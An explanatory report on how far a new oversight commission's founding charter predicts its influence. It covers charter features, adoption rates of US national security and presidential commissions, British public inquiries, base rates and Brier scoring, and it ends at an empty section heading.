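# Predicting whether a new oversight commission will matter from its founding charter

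## What a charter contains and what it means for a commission to matter

An oversight commission is a group that a government, legislature or international organisation appoints to examine a problem or monitor an activity and report its findings. Some commissions investigate disasters, and others advise on policy that nobody has written yet. A commission's charter is the document that creates it and sets its task, powers and limits. The charter may be a law, an executive order, a resolution or a minister's terms of reference. Anyone can read it on the day the commission begins, usually years before anyone can tell whether the commission changed anything. How well the charter predicts the outcome is of practical interest in December 2026 because several young bodies are working on artificial intelligence, including the UK AI Security Institute, scientific panels at the United Nations and the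 European Union, and the White House Super Intelligence Force.

Most commissions are temporary and can only persuade. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 that Congress has set up since 1989. They study an issue, report and dissolve, and Congress usually doesn't have to act on the report or even respond to it. Permanent regulatory commissions, by contrast, hold legal authority over an area of policy and can use it year after year. Both kinds belong in the comparison because the new AI bodies fit neither type well. For example, the UK AI Security Institute is a standing part of government but has no statutory powers. Including permanent bodies also makes it possible to study the effects of a legal power over many years, which can't be done with a commission that lasts eighteen months.

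### The charter features

Six features recur in charters: timeline, budget, staff, information rights, membership and reporting duties. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022) examined the statutes behind 168 US commissions created between 1989 and 2020. The examples in the table come from that work and its companion, *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin 2022). "Weak" and "strong" refer to how much the text guarantees, not how good the design is.

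| Feature | Weaker wording | Stronger wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | Report by 1 February 2014, however late the members arrive (Air Force structure commission) | Report 15 months after the first meeting (Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission) |
| Budget | "Such sums as may be necessary" (a commission on foreign aid) | $2.1 million for the first year, $1.1 million for the second (Latino museum commission) |
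| Staff | Two agencies "may detail" employees, at the commission's expense (Virgin Islands centennial) | The co-chairs hire a director and other staff outside civil-service rules (intelligence research review) |
| Information rights | Agencies must supply what the commission asks for, with no penalty if they refuse (Commission on Care) | Subpoenas for witnesses and documents, with court enforcement (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission) |
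| Membership | "Consideration should be given" to people with expertise (Future of the Army commission) | Members must have treated mental illness and have no financial interest in the treatments under review (a veterans' health commission) |
| Reporting duties | One report with whatever recommendations seem appropriate (Air Force structure commission) | Recommendations plus draft legislation (women's history museum commission) |

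How much time a commission has to work depends partly on when its deadline starts to run. Straus estimates that appointing members, recruiting staff and finding an office can take six months or more from the date of the law, so a commission with a fixed deadline a year away may have half a year for actual work. Counting from the first meeting protects that working time but leaves the report date unknown in advance. Deadlines in the US statutes range from under six months to three years or more. A very short deadline may lead to a thin report, while a very long one may mean the report arrives after the policy debate has moved on.

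A commission may not receive the budget in its charter, since a US statute often authorises a sum that Congress must then vote separately. Congressional commissions have cost from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million. Some inquiries elsewhere have cost far more. The New Statesman (2025) puts the cost of Britain's Bloody Sunday Inquiry, into the killing of civilians by soldiers in Northern Ireland in 1972, at more than £200 million. A typical commission spends most of its money on staff, and where the staff come from may matter as much as how many there are. For example, the statute for a commission on future human space flight accidents bars it from borrowing employees from NASA, the agency it would investigate.

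Information rights determine what the body may see and whom it can compel to give evidence. Congress usually uses only the weaker wording in the table. An easy improvement is to require the commission to report refusals. The Commission on Wartime Contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan had to notify congressional committees when it could not get documents or testimony, and the veterans' health commission had to report every 30 days on how well government departments were cooperating. A stronger power is the subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission could subpoena documents but not witnesses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could subpoena both, but only if its chair and vice-chair agreed or if a majority including at least one member appointed by the minority party voted for it. Straus and Wolanin found just 12 commissions since 1989 with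 any subpoena power, and one of those, the space flight commission, had never come into existence.

A charter's membership rules set how many people sit on the commission, who appoints them and what qualifies them. US commissions have had between 5 and 33 members. Letting more leaders appoint members gives more of them a stake in the result but slows the appointments. Some charters also set a voting threshold. A commission on the future of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, could make only recommendations that 11 of its 17 members approved. Straus notes that such a rule can widen support for a report or push members towards general statements that nobody objects to.

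A reporting duty requires the commission to deliver or publish a report by a set date. A duty to reply, which is much rarer, requires whoever receives the recommendations to respond, usually within a set time. Britain has no legal mechanism to ensure that government implements an inquiry's recommendations, as the New Statesman observes. The US Congress has on occasion bound itself more tightly than a duty to reply would. Five times it asked a commission to list military bases for closure or realignment, and it considered the lists under "fast track" rules, which set strict deadlines and limit debate and amendment. Members could agree that the country had too many bases and still fight to keep their local one, and the rules kept them from doing so on the floor.

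Besides these six features, a charter has a legal basis, the kind of instrument that creates the body. The legal basis determines who can abolish the body. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature and a minister can disband a panel of advisers, but ending a body created by statute normally takes another statute. The legal basis often fixes the body's powers as well. In Israel, a commission appointed by ministers has no authority to issue search warrants or obtain evidence, according to Siboni and Winner's *A Commission of Inquiry*. The justice minister can, with the government's approval, give it the powers of a full state commission, but only if a retired judge chairs it.

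### Why governments create commissions

Some of the reasons for creating a commission are good ones. The Congressional Research Service lists the need for expertise that legislators lack, problems that span several committees, and the search for agreement between parties that cannot bargain in public. Commission members who never face the voters can also propose unpopular measures. These reasons best fit an agenda commission, a temporary body that develops new policy without a crisis to prompt it. A crisis commission follows a disaster, an attack or a scandal, and its founder may be among the people it could blame.

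Critics have long argued that politicians use commissions to put off decisions and deflect responsibility. British research on why ministers appoint inquiries points to several factors, none of which measures how much there is to learn. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, modelled ministers' decisions on whether to appoint an inquiry after a crisis, and found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced them. Thomas and Cooper, in *Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment of UK public inquiries*, propose that attention in turn depends on how easily the public relates to the victims, how visible the failings are and how blameworthy somebody looks.

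Whether the tactic works is less clear. In two online experiments with 474 UK citizens, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, found no support for the idea that appointing an inquiry lowers the responsibility people assign to the minister. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) tested whether an inquiry helps bury a problem by counting newspaper articles over eight weeks about each of 40 disasters and scandals from 1984 to 2003, of which 18 led to a public inquiry and 22 did not. Coverage fell at statistically indistinguishable rates in the two groups. With only 18 inquiries, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and eight weeks is too short to test for the delays of several years that critics often have in mind.

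The more useful result here is a correction made during the newspaper study. An early version of the analysis seemed to show that inquiries make attention fade faster. But ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the scandals with the most coverage, and that coverage has the furthest to fall. The effect disappeared once the comparison group contained events with similar coverage at the start.

A charter provision can predict that a commission will matter without causing it to. Suppose that commissions with subpoena power change more than commissions without it. The power may be the reason. But a founder who wanted results might have written a strong charter, and would have acted on a weaker body's report too. Public anger could also have produced both the strong charter and the later reform. The analysis *Public inquiries* is consistent with several of these explanations being true at once,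 since it traces many failings of British inquiries to deeper structural problems, which decisions at the founding often make worse.

If the only aim is to forecast, the distinction hardly matters while the pattern holds, because a strong charter is then good evidence of the founder's intentions even if the wording has little effect by itself. It becomes important when the wording no longer reflects the intentions of whoever will receive the report. The founder may lose office before the report arrives, or a legislature may insist on strong powers for a commission whose report will go to a reluctant president. A forecaster who assumed the wording was the cause will then be overconfident. An impressive charter does not prove good faith either. A government hoping for exoneration needs an investigator whom people will believe, and one long-standing explanation for the use of judges is that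 ministers want to benefit from their authority. Serving or retired judges chaired about two thirds of the notable British inquiries between 1990 and 2005.

### Four meanings of "matter"

People who call a commission a success usually mean that government did what the commission recommended. The adoption rate measures this as the share of a commission's key recommendations that government carries out, fully or partly, within a stated period. The political scientist Jordan Tama used adoption to compare US national security commissions. Anyone can check the count, but it is easy to inflate. A commission can get full credit without changing anything if it recommends what a ministry was already drafting. Vague recommendations also score well, since almost any action satisfies them. And the count gives equal weight to a new filing requirement and the reorganisation of an entire department. A partial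 remedy is to check, for every recommendation, whether a bill or plan to the same effect existed before the report.

A commission can also change the behaviour of the people and organisations it oversees without any new law. For example, an agency may start releasing records it used to withhold, or a company may repair a fault before the hearing. The measure of this effect is observable conduct before and after, such as accident rates or the time a company takes to fix a known flaw. This comparison can overstate the commission's effect, because the event that prompted the commission has usually frightened everyone already. A railway that has just had its worst year for accidents will also probably have a better one next, even without an inquiry. The comparison can understate the effect too, because organisations that expect an investigation may reform before it opens, and a comparison that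 starts on opening day will miss the change.

Public understanding is harder to measure. Surveys can show whether people know and believe a commission's findings, and press coverage shows whether they had much chance to hear of them. But in the 2006 experiments, an inquiry's credibility depended on whether people found the content of its report acceptable, so a poll in which most people trust the report may show only that it matched their views. Coverage is no better a measure of understanding, since in the 2007 study it dropped steeply within two or three weeks of an event, whatever the government did.

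The last meaning is the body's own survival, which is the easiest to check and to overrate. Congress designed the US Commission on International Religious Freedom to last four years and has renewed it repeatedly since 1998. The renewals are evidence that enough legislators wanted it to continue, but not that it improved religious freedom. A permanent body may survive because it causes nobody trouble. A temporary commission is usually meant to close. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, for example, had to disband 60 days after submitting its report. Survival matters mainly as a precondition, since a body that the government abolishes halfway through its task will probably do poorly on the other measures.

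### Making and scoring a forecast

A commission can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another, so a forecast needs a resolution criterion, which is an observable test, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. "Will the panel be influential?" doesn't include such a test. A forecaster could instead ask, "Will parliament enact at least one numbered recommendation from the panel's first report by 31 December 2027?", but should also decide beforehand how to count a recommendation that is only partly enacted.

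A forecaster starts from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred, and then adjusts it for what the charter adds. For example, before reading a new congressional commission's statute, a forecaster should put the chance that it will have subpoena power near 7 per cent, because 12 of the 168 commissions in Straus's count had it. The hard part is deciding which past cases are comparable. The 168 include bodies that organise anniversaries and have no use for subpoenas. Excluding those raises the rate, but each exclusion leaves fewer cases from which to estimate it.

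The Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score, as ignorance does. If events happen 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.7 will average 0.21 in the long run. One who always says 0.9 will average 0.25, the same as a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 0.5. The difference is small, and luck can easily hide it over a handful of forecasts.

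## How often US national security commissions got their recommendations adopted

The fullest statistics on what becomes of a commission's recommendations come from the political scientist Jordan Tama, who studied US panels on national security. He found an adoption rate of about 30% for commissions created without a crisis and nearly twice that for crisis commissions. The usual view in Washington was that such panels achieve very little. Tama's book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) quotes the scholar Mark Fenster, who put their influence somewhere "from marginal to nil", and Sidney Drell, a veteran of many panels, who thought their batting averages were worse than a good baseball player's, which is about three hits in ten.

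### Which commissions and recommendations Tama counted

Tama counted a panel as a commission if it was temporary and purely advisory, was created by Congress or the executive branch, had at least two members, including at least one private citizen, and had to deliver a final report within four years. The book covers the 51 such panels that reported on national security between January 1981 and the end of 2006. The final dataset, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013), extends to January 2009 and includes 55.

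The definition leaves out the base-closure commissions, whose lists the president and Congress had to accept or reject without revision. That exclusion makes sense for Tama's purpose, which was to explain how a body with no formal power gets its recommendations adopted. But it makes predicting results from charters harder, because the commissions with the strongest legal hold on the people they advised are missing. Other exclusions are more debatable. The intelligence scholar Erik Dahl, reviewing the book in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012), questioned the omission of a report on the 1996 Khobar Towers bombing in Saudi Arabia. Tama had treated the report as the work of one general, but the general had led a task force. Dahl still judged the dataset well developed.

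For each commission, Tama identified the recommendations its report emphasised most, then checked whether the government adopted each one fully, partly or not at all within two years of the report. Counting only these recommendations prevents dozens of minor ones from raising a commission's score. The method still requires judgement about which recommendations a report emphasises and how much action counts as partial adoption.

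The two-year limit can decide whether a recommendation counts as adopted. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel on long-term security threats, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press barely covered the report and the new Bush administration largely ignored it, according to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011). After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002, 22 months after the report. If the attacks had come six months later, the recommendation would probably have missed the limit. The main proposals of the 2006 Iraq Study Group missed it. President Bush rejected them, and they guided US policy only after Barack Obama took office in January 2009.

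### The adoption rates

Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, a memo to a new commission on AI, give the rates for all 55 commissions:

| Share of key recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

Adoption rates depend heavily on whether partial adoption counts, and people who quote them don't always say which version they mean. Tama and Kirchhoff told their readers to expect some government action on about half of their recommendations, which is the rate for agenda commissions with partial adoption included. In a memo that still used the study as a benchmark, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) gave "about half" as the rate for crisis commissions. That is roughly right for full adoption, but the rate is 71 per cent with partial adoption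 included.

Results also varied widely around these averages. Some agenda commissions produced no significant change, while the best did as well as important crisis commissions. Tama and Kirchhoff conclude that a commission's own work matters at least as much as its circumstances, but they had reason to be encouraging because they were addressing a commission that was about to start.

The distinction helps a forecaster only modestly, although Tama considers it the most important condition for a commission's influence. Suppose that each type of commission produces half of all key recommendations, so that the government fully adopts 43.5 per cent overall. A forecaster who always gives 43.5 per cent will have an average Brier score of 0.246, while one who gives 56 per cent for crisis commissions and 31 per cent for agenda commissions will average 0.230. Other factors must therefore account for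 most of the variation in whether individual recommendations are adopted.

Adoption is also a fairly easy test of success. Dahl points out that Tama counts a commission as successful if it prompts a new law or policy, even if the policy later has no good effect. The Crowe Commission, which investigated the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa, qualifies because funding for embassy security rose. Dahl thinks the definition is reasonable, since most commissions disband long before anyone can carry out their proposals in full. It also helps explain why Tama's conclusions are much more positive than those of Amy Zegart, another scholar of these panels. Zegart reviewed twelve commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 2001 and found that they achieved little, although most had called for much the same reorganisation. Most commissions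 of the 1990s also did not follow a major crisis, so by Tama's own account they should have done badly.

### What predicted adoption

*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama 2011), the book's statistical chapter, tests three hypotheses on the 51 commissions in the earlier dataset: that commissions have more impact if they respond to a crisis, if the executive branch creates them, and if their mandate is narrow.

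The first hypothesis is based on the idea that reform in Washington normally needs an outside push. Agencies protect their territory and a minority of senators can block a bill, so existing policy tends to survive. A disaster or scandal makes that policy unpopular and creates demand for a replacement. The second hypothesis is mostly about speed. A president can appoint a panel in days, while Congress takes much longer, and the public may have lost interest by the time a congressional commission reports. Straus's estimate that a congressional commission can need six months or more to get going fits this explanation. Tama also expected congressional panels to be more polarised and so less likely to agree. A commission with a narrow mandate should find it easier to reach unanimity and then to campaign for its proposals.

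Tama also considered two rival explanations. The first was that commissions succeed because of their expertise. Tama tested this alongside the main hypotheses using regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with impact when the others are held constant. The second was that commissions rarely cause change, and that governments adopt what they would have done anyway. Adoption counts can't test this, so Tama used case studies of eight commissions on terrorism. For the book as a whole, Tama interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials.

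Tama reports that the statistical results matched the theory. Commissions had more impact when they followed a crisis, came from the executive or had a narrow mandate, and political credibility usually mattered more than specialised knowledge. The direction of the crisis effect seems fairly certain, but its size is much less so. If 20 of the 55 commissions were crisis commissions and adoption rates had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, the 25-point gap in full adoption would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 43 points. Both inputs are assumptions, but a standard deviation that large is plausible if some commissions got nothing adopted and others nearly everything. Because Tama studied every commission that met the definition, the interval describes uncertainty about applying the gap to future commissions.

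The separate effects of founder and mandate are probably harder to estimate, because the favourable conditions can occur together. In January 2004 the weapons inspector David Kay told Congress that he had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Within days President Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission by executive order, mainly to relieve the political pressure. The commission was therefore both prompted by a scandal and founded by a president. Its mandate covered the intelligence agencies' failings but not how the White House had used their work, and leading Democrats objected to this.

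Expectations were low, and a New York Times editorial suggested that the commission could have saved time and paper by not publishing its report. Yet after the report appeared in March 2005, with 74 proposals, Bush ordered agency heads to explain how they would carry out each one, and a White House adviser met them repeatedly to push for action. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch, which its director had opposed, and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Officials whom Tama interviewed said that the White House had not considered anything on that scale before the report, and that the changes would not have happened without it. Their accounts are better evidence of influence than an adoption count, because they address whether the changes were already planned. The case also shows a weakness in using adoption rates to assess commissions with narrow mandates,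 since the rate doesn't account for questions the founder kept off the agenda, even the one most people wanted answered.

Besides speed, authority over agencies may explain the advantage of executive commissions. Bush could order the agencies to change, while a congressional commission has to persuade either a president who didn't ask for it or a legislature that must pass a bill. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama argues that presidents can use commissions to assert power over agencies, because the reforms that commissions inspire often centralise policy making. If this authority is the main reason for the advantage, a forecaster should ask whether the founder controls the people who will have to act. An executive order is only a rough sign of that control. Despite the weaker record of congressional commissions, Congress created 29 of the 45 national security panels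 that Tama counted between 1993 and 2011.

### How much of this a charter contains

A crisis is a circumstance rather than a charter feature, so two commissions with identical charters could differ on it. A forecaster can usually identify a crisis on the commission's first day, but from the news rather than the legal text. A crisis can also come later, as with Hart-Rudman, which began as an agenda commission and got its department only because a catastrophe followed its report.

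The other two conditions do appear in the founding document. The legal basis shows whether Congress or the executive created the commission, and the statement of its task shows how wide the mandate is, although "narrow" is a matter of degree. Membership is covered indirectly, by the rival hypothesis about expertise. None of Tama's three hypotheses is about budget, staff, information rights or reporting duties, so the main findings don't show whether a subpoena power or an extra million dollars raises the adoption rate. National security panels would also be an awkward group for studying a duty to reply, since by definition they could all only advise.

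### Bipartisan credibility as the explanation

*A Theory of Commission Influence* (Tama 2011) attributes an advisory body's influence mainly to its political credibility, which comes from having members who are independent of the president and Congress, have high standing and come from both parties. When such people sign a unanimous report, politicians learn that the proposals are probably sound and that supporting them is politically safe. After a crisis, when many people want reform but disagree about which one, the report gives them a single plan to support. Expertise plays a smaller part in this account, although the 2019 memo gives the two equal weight.

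Unanimity can't explain much of the variation, because more than two thirds of the commissions Tama studied achieved it. A lack of unanimity may be more informative. Only 11 of the 18 members of the 2010 commission on the federal deficit endorsed its final proposals, and by the following summer Tama thought a deal based on them was a long shot before the 2012 election. Twelve of the 18 were serving members of Congress, who faced the same party pressure as in their ordinary work. The membership was known at the start, so a split was partly predictable. Tama also blames the lack of a sense of crisis and the proposals' direct effect on people's living standards.

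Hagenstein (1977), in *Commissions and Public Land Policies*, argued that consensus often produces vague recommendations and reports without passion, which are unlikely to convince the public, Congress or the president. But vague recommendations tend to score well in adoption counts, so the wording could explain part of any link between unanimity and adoption.

The theory also implies that a commission's endorsement should make a policy more attractive to the public. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, tested this in four survey experiments. They described one of them in The Conversation. Respondents read about a policy encouraging police departments to bring in independent investigators when officers kill civilians. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four versions, which credited the policy to:

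- the federal government
- President Obama
- Obama, acting on the recommendation of his policing task force
- Obama and the task force, with a description of its co-chairs' expertise

People who read that Obama had relied on the task force approved of his handling of the issue no more than people who read that he had acted alone. The two groups were also about equally confident that police departments or independent investigators could conduct a fair review. The other experiments led to the same conclusion.

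These results count against the idea that commissions work by winning over the public, at least when a president is already in favour. They fit the British experiments on inquiries, in which people judged an inquiry's credibility partly by whether they liked its findings. They are weaker evidence against the rest of Tama's theory. The experiments that produced them used online volunteers and presidential actions by Obama alone, and the policing test described the co-chairs' expertise, not a unanimous agreement between rival parties. More importantly, commissions often have to persuade legislators and officials. A senator might vote for a plan because respected members of both parties have signed it, even if their signatures don't change voters' minds. Tama's interviews support this explanation, although some interviewees had served on the commissions and may have overrated their influence.

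A forecaster should therefore give little weight to eminent members' ability to win public support, and more to their standing with the people who will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

### Presidential commissions from Truman to Nixon

Thomas Wolanin's *Presidential Advisory Commissions* (1975) was the first systematic study of what governments did with commission reports. It traced the response to 99 commissions that presidents appointed between 1945 and the end of Richard Nixon's first term. These commissions covered all areas of policy, so they can help show whether national security is a special case.

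Later writers have reported the results differently. Hagenstein, writing two years after the book and citing pages 133 to 139, says that presidents supported significant or major recommendations from 68 per cent of the commissions, by sending a message to Congress, introducing a bill or taking administrative action. Significant or major recommendations from 58 per cent of the commissions were carried out. Tama, citing almost the same pages, says that roughly half of the commissions had an important recommendation acted on. Moore (1985), in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, cites page 138 for the claim that over two thirds had a principal recommendation adopted, but this is probably the figure for presidential support. Hagenstein's 58 per cent is the safest of the three adoption figures, because Hagenstein separates presidential support from adoption.

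Wolanin's 58 per cent is the share of commissions that had any major success, while Tama's 56 per cent is the share of recommendations adopted, so the similar figures don't show that the studies agree. If a commission makes five key recommendations and each has an independent 31 per cent chance of full adoption, the chance that at least one is fully adopted is 84 per cent. In practice a government that likes one proposal will tend to like the others, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 31 per cent. A forecast of whether a government will adopt any recommendation should therefore start from a much higher probability than a forecast about one named proposal.

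Wolanin's two percentages also suggest that recommendations fail mostly at the stage of winning the president's support. If hardly any commission succeeded without that support, then about 85 per cent of the commissions that had it (58 divided by 68) got something major done. Moore cites a similar figure from a book by Terrence Tutchings. Congress enacted legislation in over 80 per cent of cases where presidents proposed measures based on a commission's work, compared with 46 per cent for presidents' domestic initiatives in general. Some of that difference must reflect presidents' choice of which reports to back. Wolanin also counted administrative action as a form of support, so his measures of support and success overlap. Even so, a forecaster should probably revise the estimate most when the president responds to the report, by which time the charter has been public for a year or more.

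Of the five purposes that Wolanin identified for these commissions, policy analysis was the most common and responding to a crisis ranked fourth. Presidential commissions therefore had a fair record in a period when most of them did not follow a disaster, which is at least compatible with Tama's finding that executive commissions do better.

### State task forces on autism insurance

None of these figures shows what would have happened without a commission. *"Blue Ribbon" Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy* (Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty, 2015) comes closer by examining US state laws between 2001 and 2010 that required health insurers to pay for autism therapy. Several states set up task forces to advise on the question, while others didn't. Indiana passed the first law in 2001. Insurers opposed the laws because therapy is expensive, and relatively weak patient groups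 campaigned for them.

Ritchey (2015), in *State "Blue Ribbon" commissions can help small interest groups*, reports that 20 per cent of states where insurers gave the most money to politicians created a task force, compared with 50 per cent of states where the industry was weakest. In states with many autism groups, 45 per cent of task forces recommended a law, but none did where autism groups were weak or where insurers gave generously. A task force's recommendation made a state 120 per cent more likely to pass the law. Neither insurers nor autism groups had a direct influence on the vote once the researchers accounted for the recommendation.

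The task forces may have changed the outcome, and interest groups may have had to work through them. But task forces were also more likely to recommend the law in states where insurers were weak and autism groups strong, and campaign donations capture only part of that difference. Legislators who already wanted the law may have created a task force to help pass it. The sample is small too. If 20 to 50 per cent of the states created a task force, there were 10 to 25 of them, and probably no more than about a dozen recommended the law.

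The study's findings about the early stages may be more useful for forecasting. The insurers succeeded mostly by preventing task forces from being created or from recommending anything, before any legislator had a report to vote on. Ritchey remarks that most state task forces are never heard from again. An adoption rate based on published recommendations leaves those failures out, so a forecast made when a commission is founded should also allow for the chance that it never makes a clear recommendation.

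## Powers to compel evidence and duties to reply: British inquiries and permanent oversight bodies

British public inquiries help to separate the effects of the power to compel evidence from those of a duty to reply to the report. Most inquiries have strong legal powers to obtain evidence, but none can oblige the government to answer its recommendations. Nearly all of them follow a disaster or scandal, so they are crisis commissions, the type that did best in Tama's figures.

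### What an inquiry can compel

A British minister can set up an inquiry informally, with no power to compel witnesses, or under the *Inquiries Act 2005*. Section 21 of the Act lets the chair send a notice, without the minister's permission, that requires a person to attend and give evidence or to produce documents. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the High Court can enforce the notice.

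The government expected inquiry chairs to use their power to compel evidence sparingly. According to the explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, people comply with the vast majority of informal requests. The power exists partly for witnesses who refuse, but a formal notice also gives legal cover to witnesses who want to cooperate and can't safely do so, for example because they have signed a confidentiality agreement. The number of notices a chair has issued is therefore a poor measure of how useful the power is, especially since the possibility of a notice may be enough to make people hand over documents.

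An inquiry can also use this power against the government that created it. In 2023 Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, demanded unredacted WhatsApp messages from Boris Johnson's time as prime minister. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, challenged the demand in the High Court and lost.

An inquiry with the power to compel evidence can still be slow to obtain it. The inquiry into undercover policing began in July 2015 and held its first public hearing in November 2020. *Public inquiries* attributes much of the delay to tension with the Metropolitan Police over what information to disclose and how to hear witnesses.

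An inquiry's powers can also change after it begins. The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software, whose faulty accounts led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent branch managers, began without statutory powers, but the government later converted it into a statutory inquiry. A forecast based on the original terms of reference would have underestimated what evidence the inquiry could obtain.

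### What ministers keep for themselves

Ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, choose its chair and write its terms of reference. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005* they must consult the chair before setting or amending those terms, but they don't need the chair's agreement. The Act also provides for suspending an inquiry, ending it and restricting public access to its evidence. It does not require ministers to reply to the inquiry's report.

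No minister has ever removed a chair or terminated an inquiry, according to the Institute for Government's explainer *Public inquiries*, although the Act makes inquiries look easy to shut down. With no terminations among the 63 inquiries that ministers across the UK have launched since 2005, a forecaster could put the risk for a new one below about 5 per cent, which is probably lower than the Act alone would suggest. Ministers have probably held back for political reasons. Bereaved families have often campaigned for years to get an inquiry, and closing it early would look like a cover-up.

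Ministers can delay an inquiry for a long time without ending it. In December 2025 the health secretary announced an inquiry into the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Trust, a mental health trust in the north-east of England. The inquiry still had no chair in September 2026, and an inquiry can't begin its main work without one.

### Time and cost

Inquiries that have finished since 1990 took just over three years on average, ranging from 45 days for one into a minister's conduct to more than 13 years for one into hospital deaths in Northern Ireland. Statutory inquiries have taken about twice as long as non-statutory ones. This must be partly because ministers tend to use the Act for the largest and most contested subjects. But formal powers also bring in lawyers, and anyone the report criticises has a chance to respond before publication. Strong information rights in a British charter are therefore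 a reason to expect a late report, whatever the exact cause.

A late report often reaches people who didn't commission it. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, lasted seven years. In that time, Britain had five prime ministers and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state.

Inquiries can overrun even when they have a deadline. The grooming gangs inquiry, which covers group-based child sexual exploitation, has three years and a budget of £65 million, but the Institute for Government points out that such limits often slip. It gives the example of the Post Office inquiry, which was meant to report in 2022 and was still running more than three years later. One reason for the delays is that government departments aren't ready to hand over their evidence.

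*Public inquiries* reports that the average cost of an inquiry rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the following ten years. A few very large inquiries raise the second average, so a typical one probably costs much less. The Covid-19 inquiry had cost more than £192 million by December 2025, and the government had spent another £100 million responding to it. Baroness Anderson, answering for the government in Hansard (2026), put the inquiry's own spending at about £31 million over six months. British inquiries do not have an excellent record despite such spending, so a large budget is not enough to make a commission matter.

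### What happens to the recommendations

The Thirlwall Inquiry, which the government set up after the murders of babies at a hospital in Chester, checked whether the recommendations of 29 earlier inquiries, going back to 1994, had been adopted. It found that 302 of more than 1,400 had been, or just under 22 per cent.

The Thirlwall figure is far below Tama's 56 per cent for US crisis commissions, but it covers every recommendation, not just the main ones. The inquiries made about 48 recommendations each, many of which must have been minor. Recommendations whose outcome is hard to trace are also likely to be counted as not adopted. So the gap doesn't show that British governments ignore inquiries more than American governments ignore commissions.

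It does show which base rate to use. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether the government will adopt a recommendation picked at random from a British inquiry's report. If the true rate is 22 per cent, forecasting 22 per cent gives an average Brier score of 0.17. Using Tama's 56 per cent gives 0.29, which is worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. It is hardly worth asking whether the government will adopt at least one recommendation, since the average inquiry in the Thirlwall count had about ten adopted.

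Weak follow-up to inquiries is an old complaint. A 2017 Institute for Government study of inquiries since 1990 found that £639 million had been spent on 68 inquiries, and that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of them (Kirkaldy, 2017, *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government*). Emma Norris, who wrote the study, said in the institute's press release that implementation was patchy and that there was no proper procedure for holding the government to account.

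A House of Lords committee reached much the same view in September 2024. It thought inquiries were failing "chiefly because when they report there is no obligation on government to act", as Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations* quotes it. Ministers also don't have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Another Lords committee had reviewed the Inquiries Act in 2014, and successive governments had failed to carry out its proposals. The 2024 committee called that failure "inexcusable", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What's on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024).

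The evidence doesn't quite support "chiefly". No British inquiry comes with a duty to reply, so there are none with that duty to compare against. Late reports, changes of government and overlong lists of recommendations could each produce the same poor record.

The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee mainly recommended a new parliamentary committee to monitor what governments do about inquiry recommendations, according to UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024). It also wanted inquiries to have a timescale. By convention, governments answer select committee reports within two months, but the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, almost five months after the committee's report.

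Readers of the response disagreed about how much the government had accepted. Lord Norton, who chaired the committee, said the government had agreed with all the principal recommendations, though he warned about the detail (UK Parliament, *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, 2025). The barristers at 2 Hare Court (2025) counted six acceptances out of nine. Both could be right, depending on which recommendations are "principal". The outcome of a forecast that "the government accepts the recommendations" would therefore have been disputed, and acceptance is only a promise to carry them out.

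### Changes since 2025

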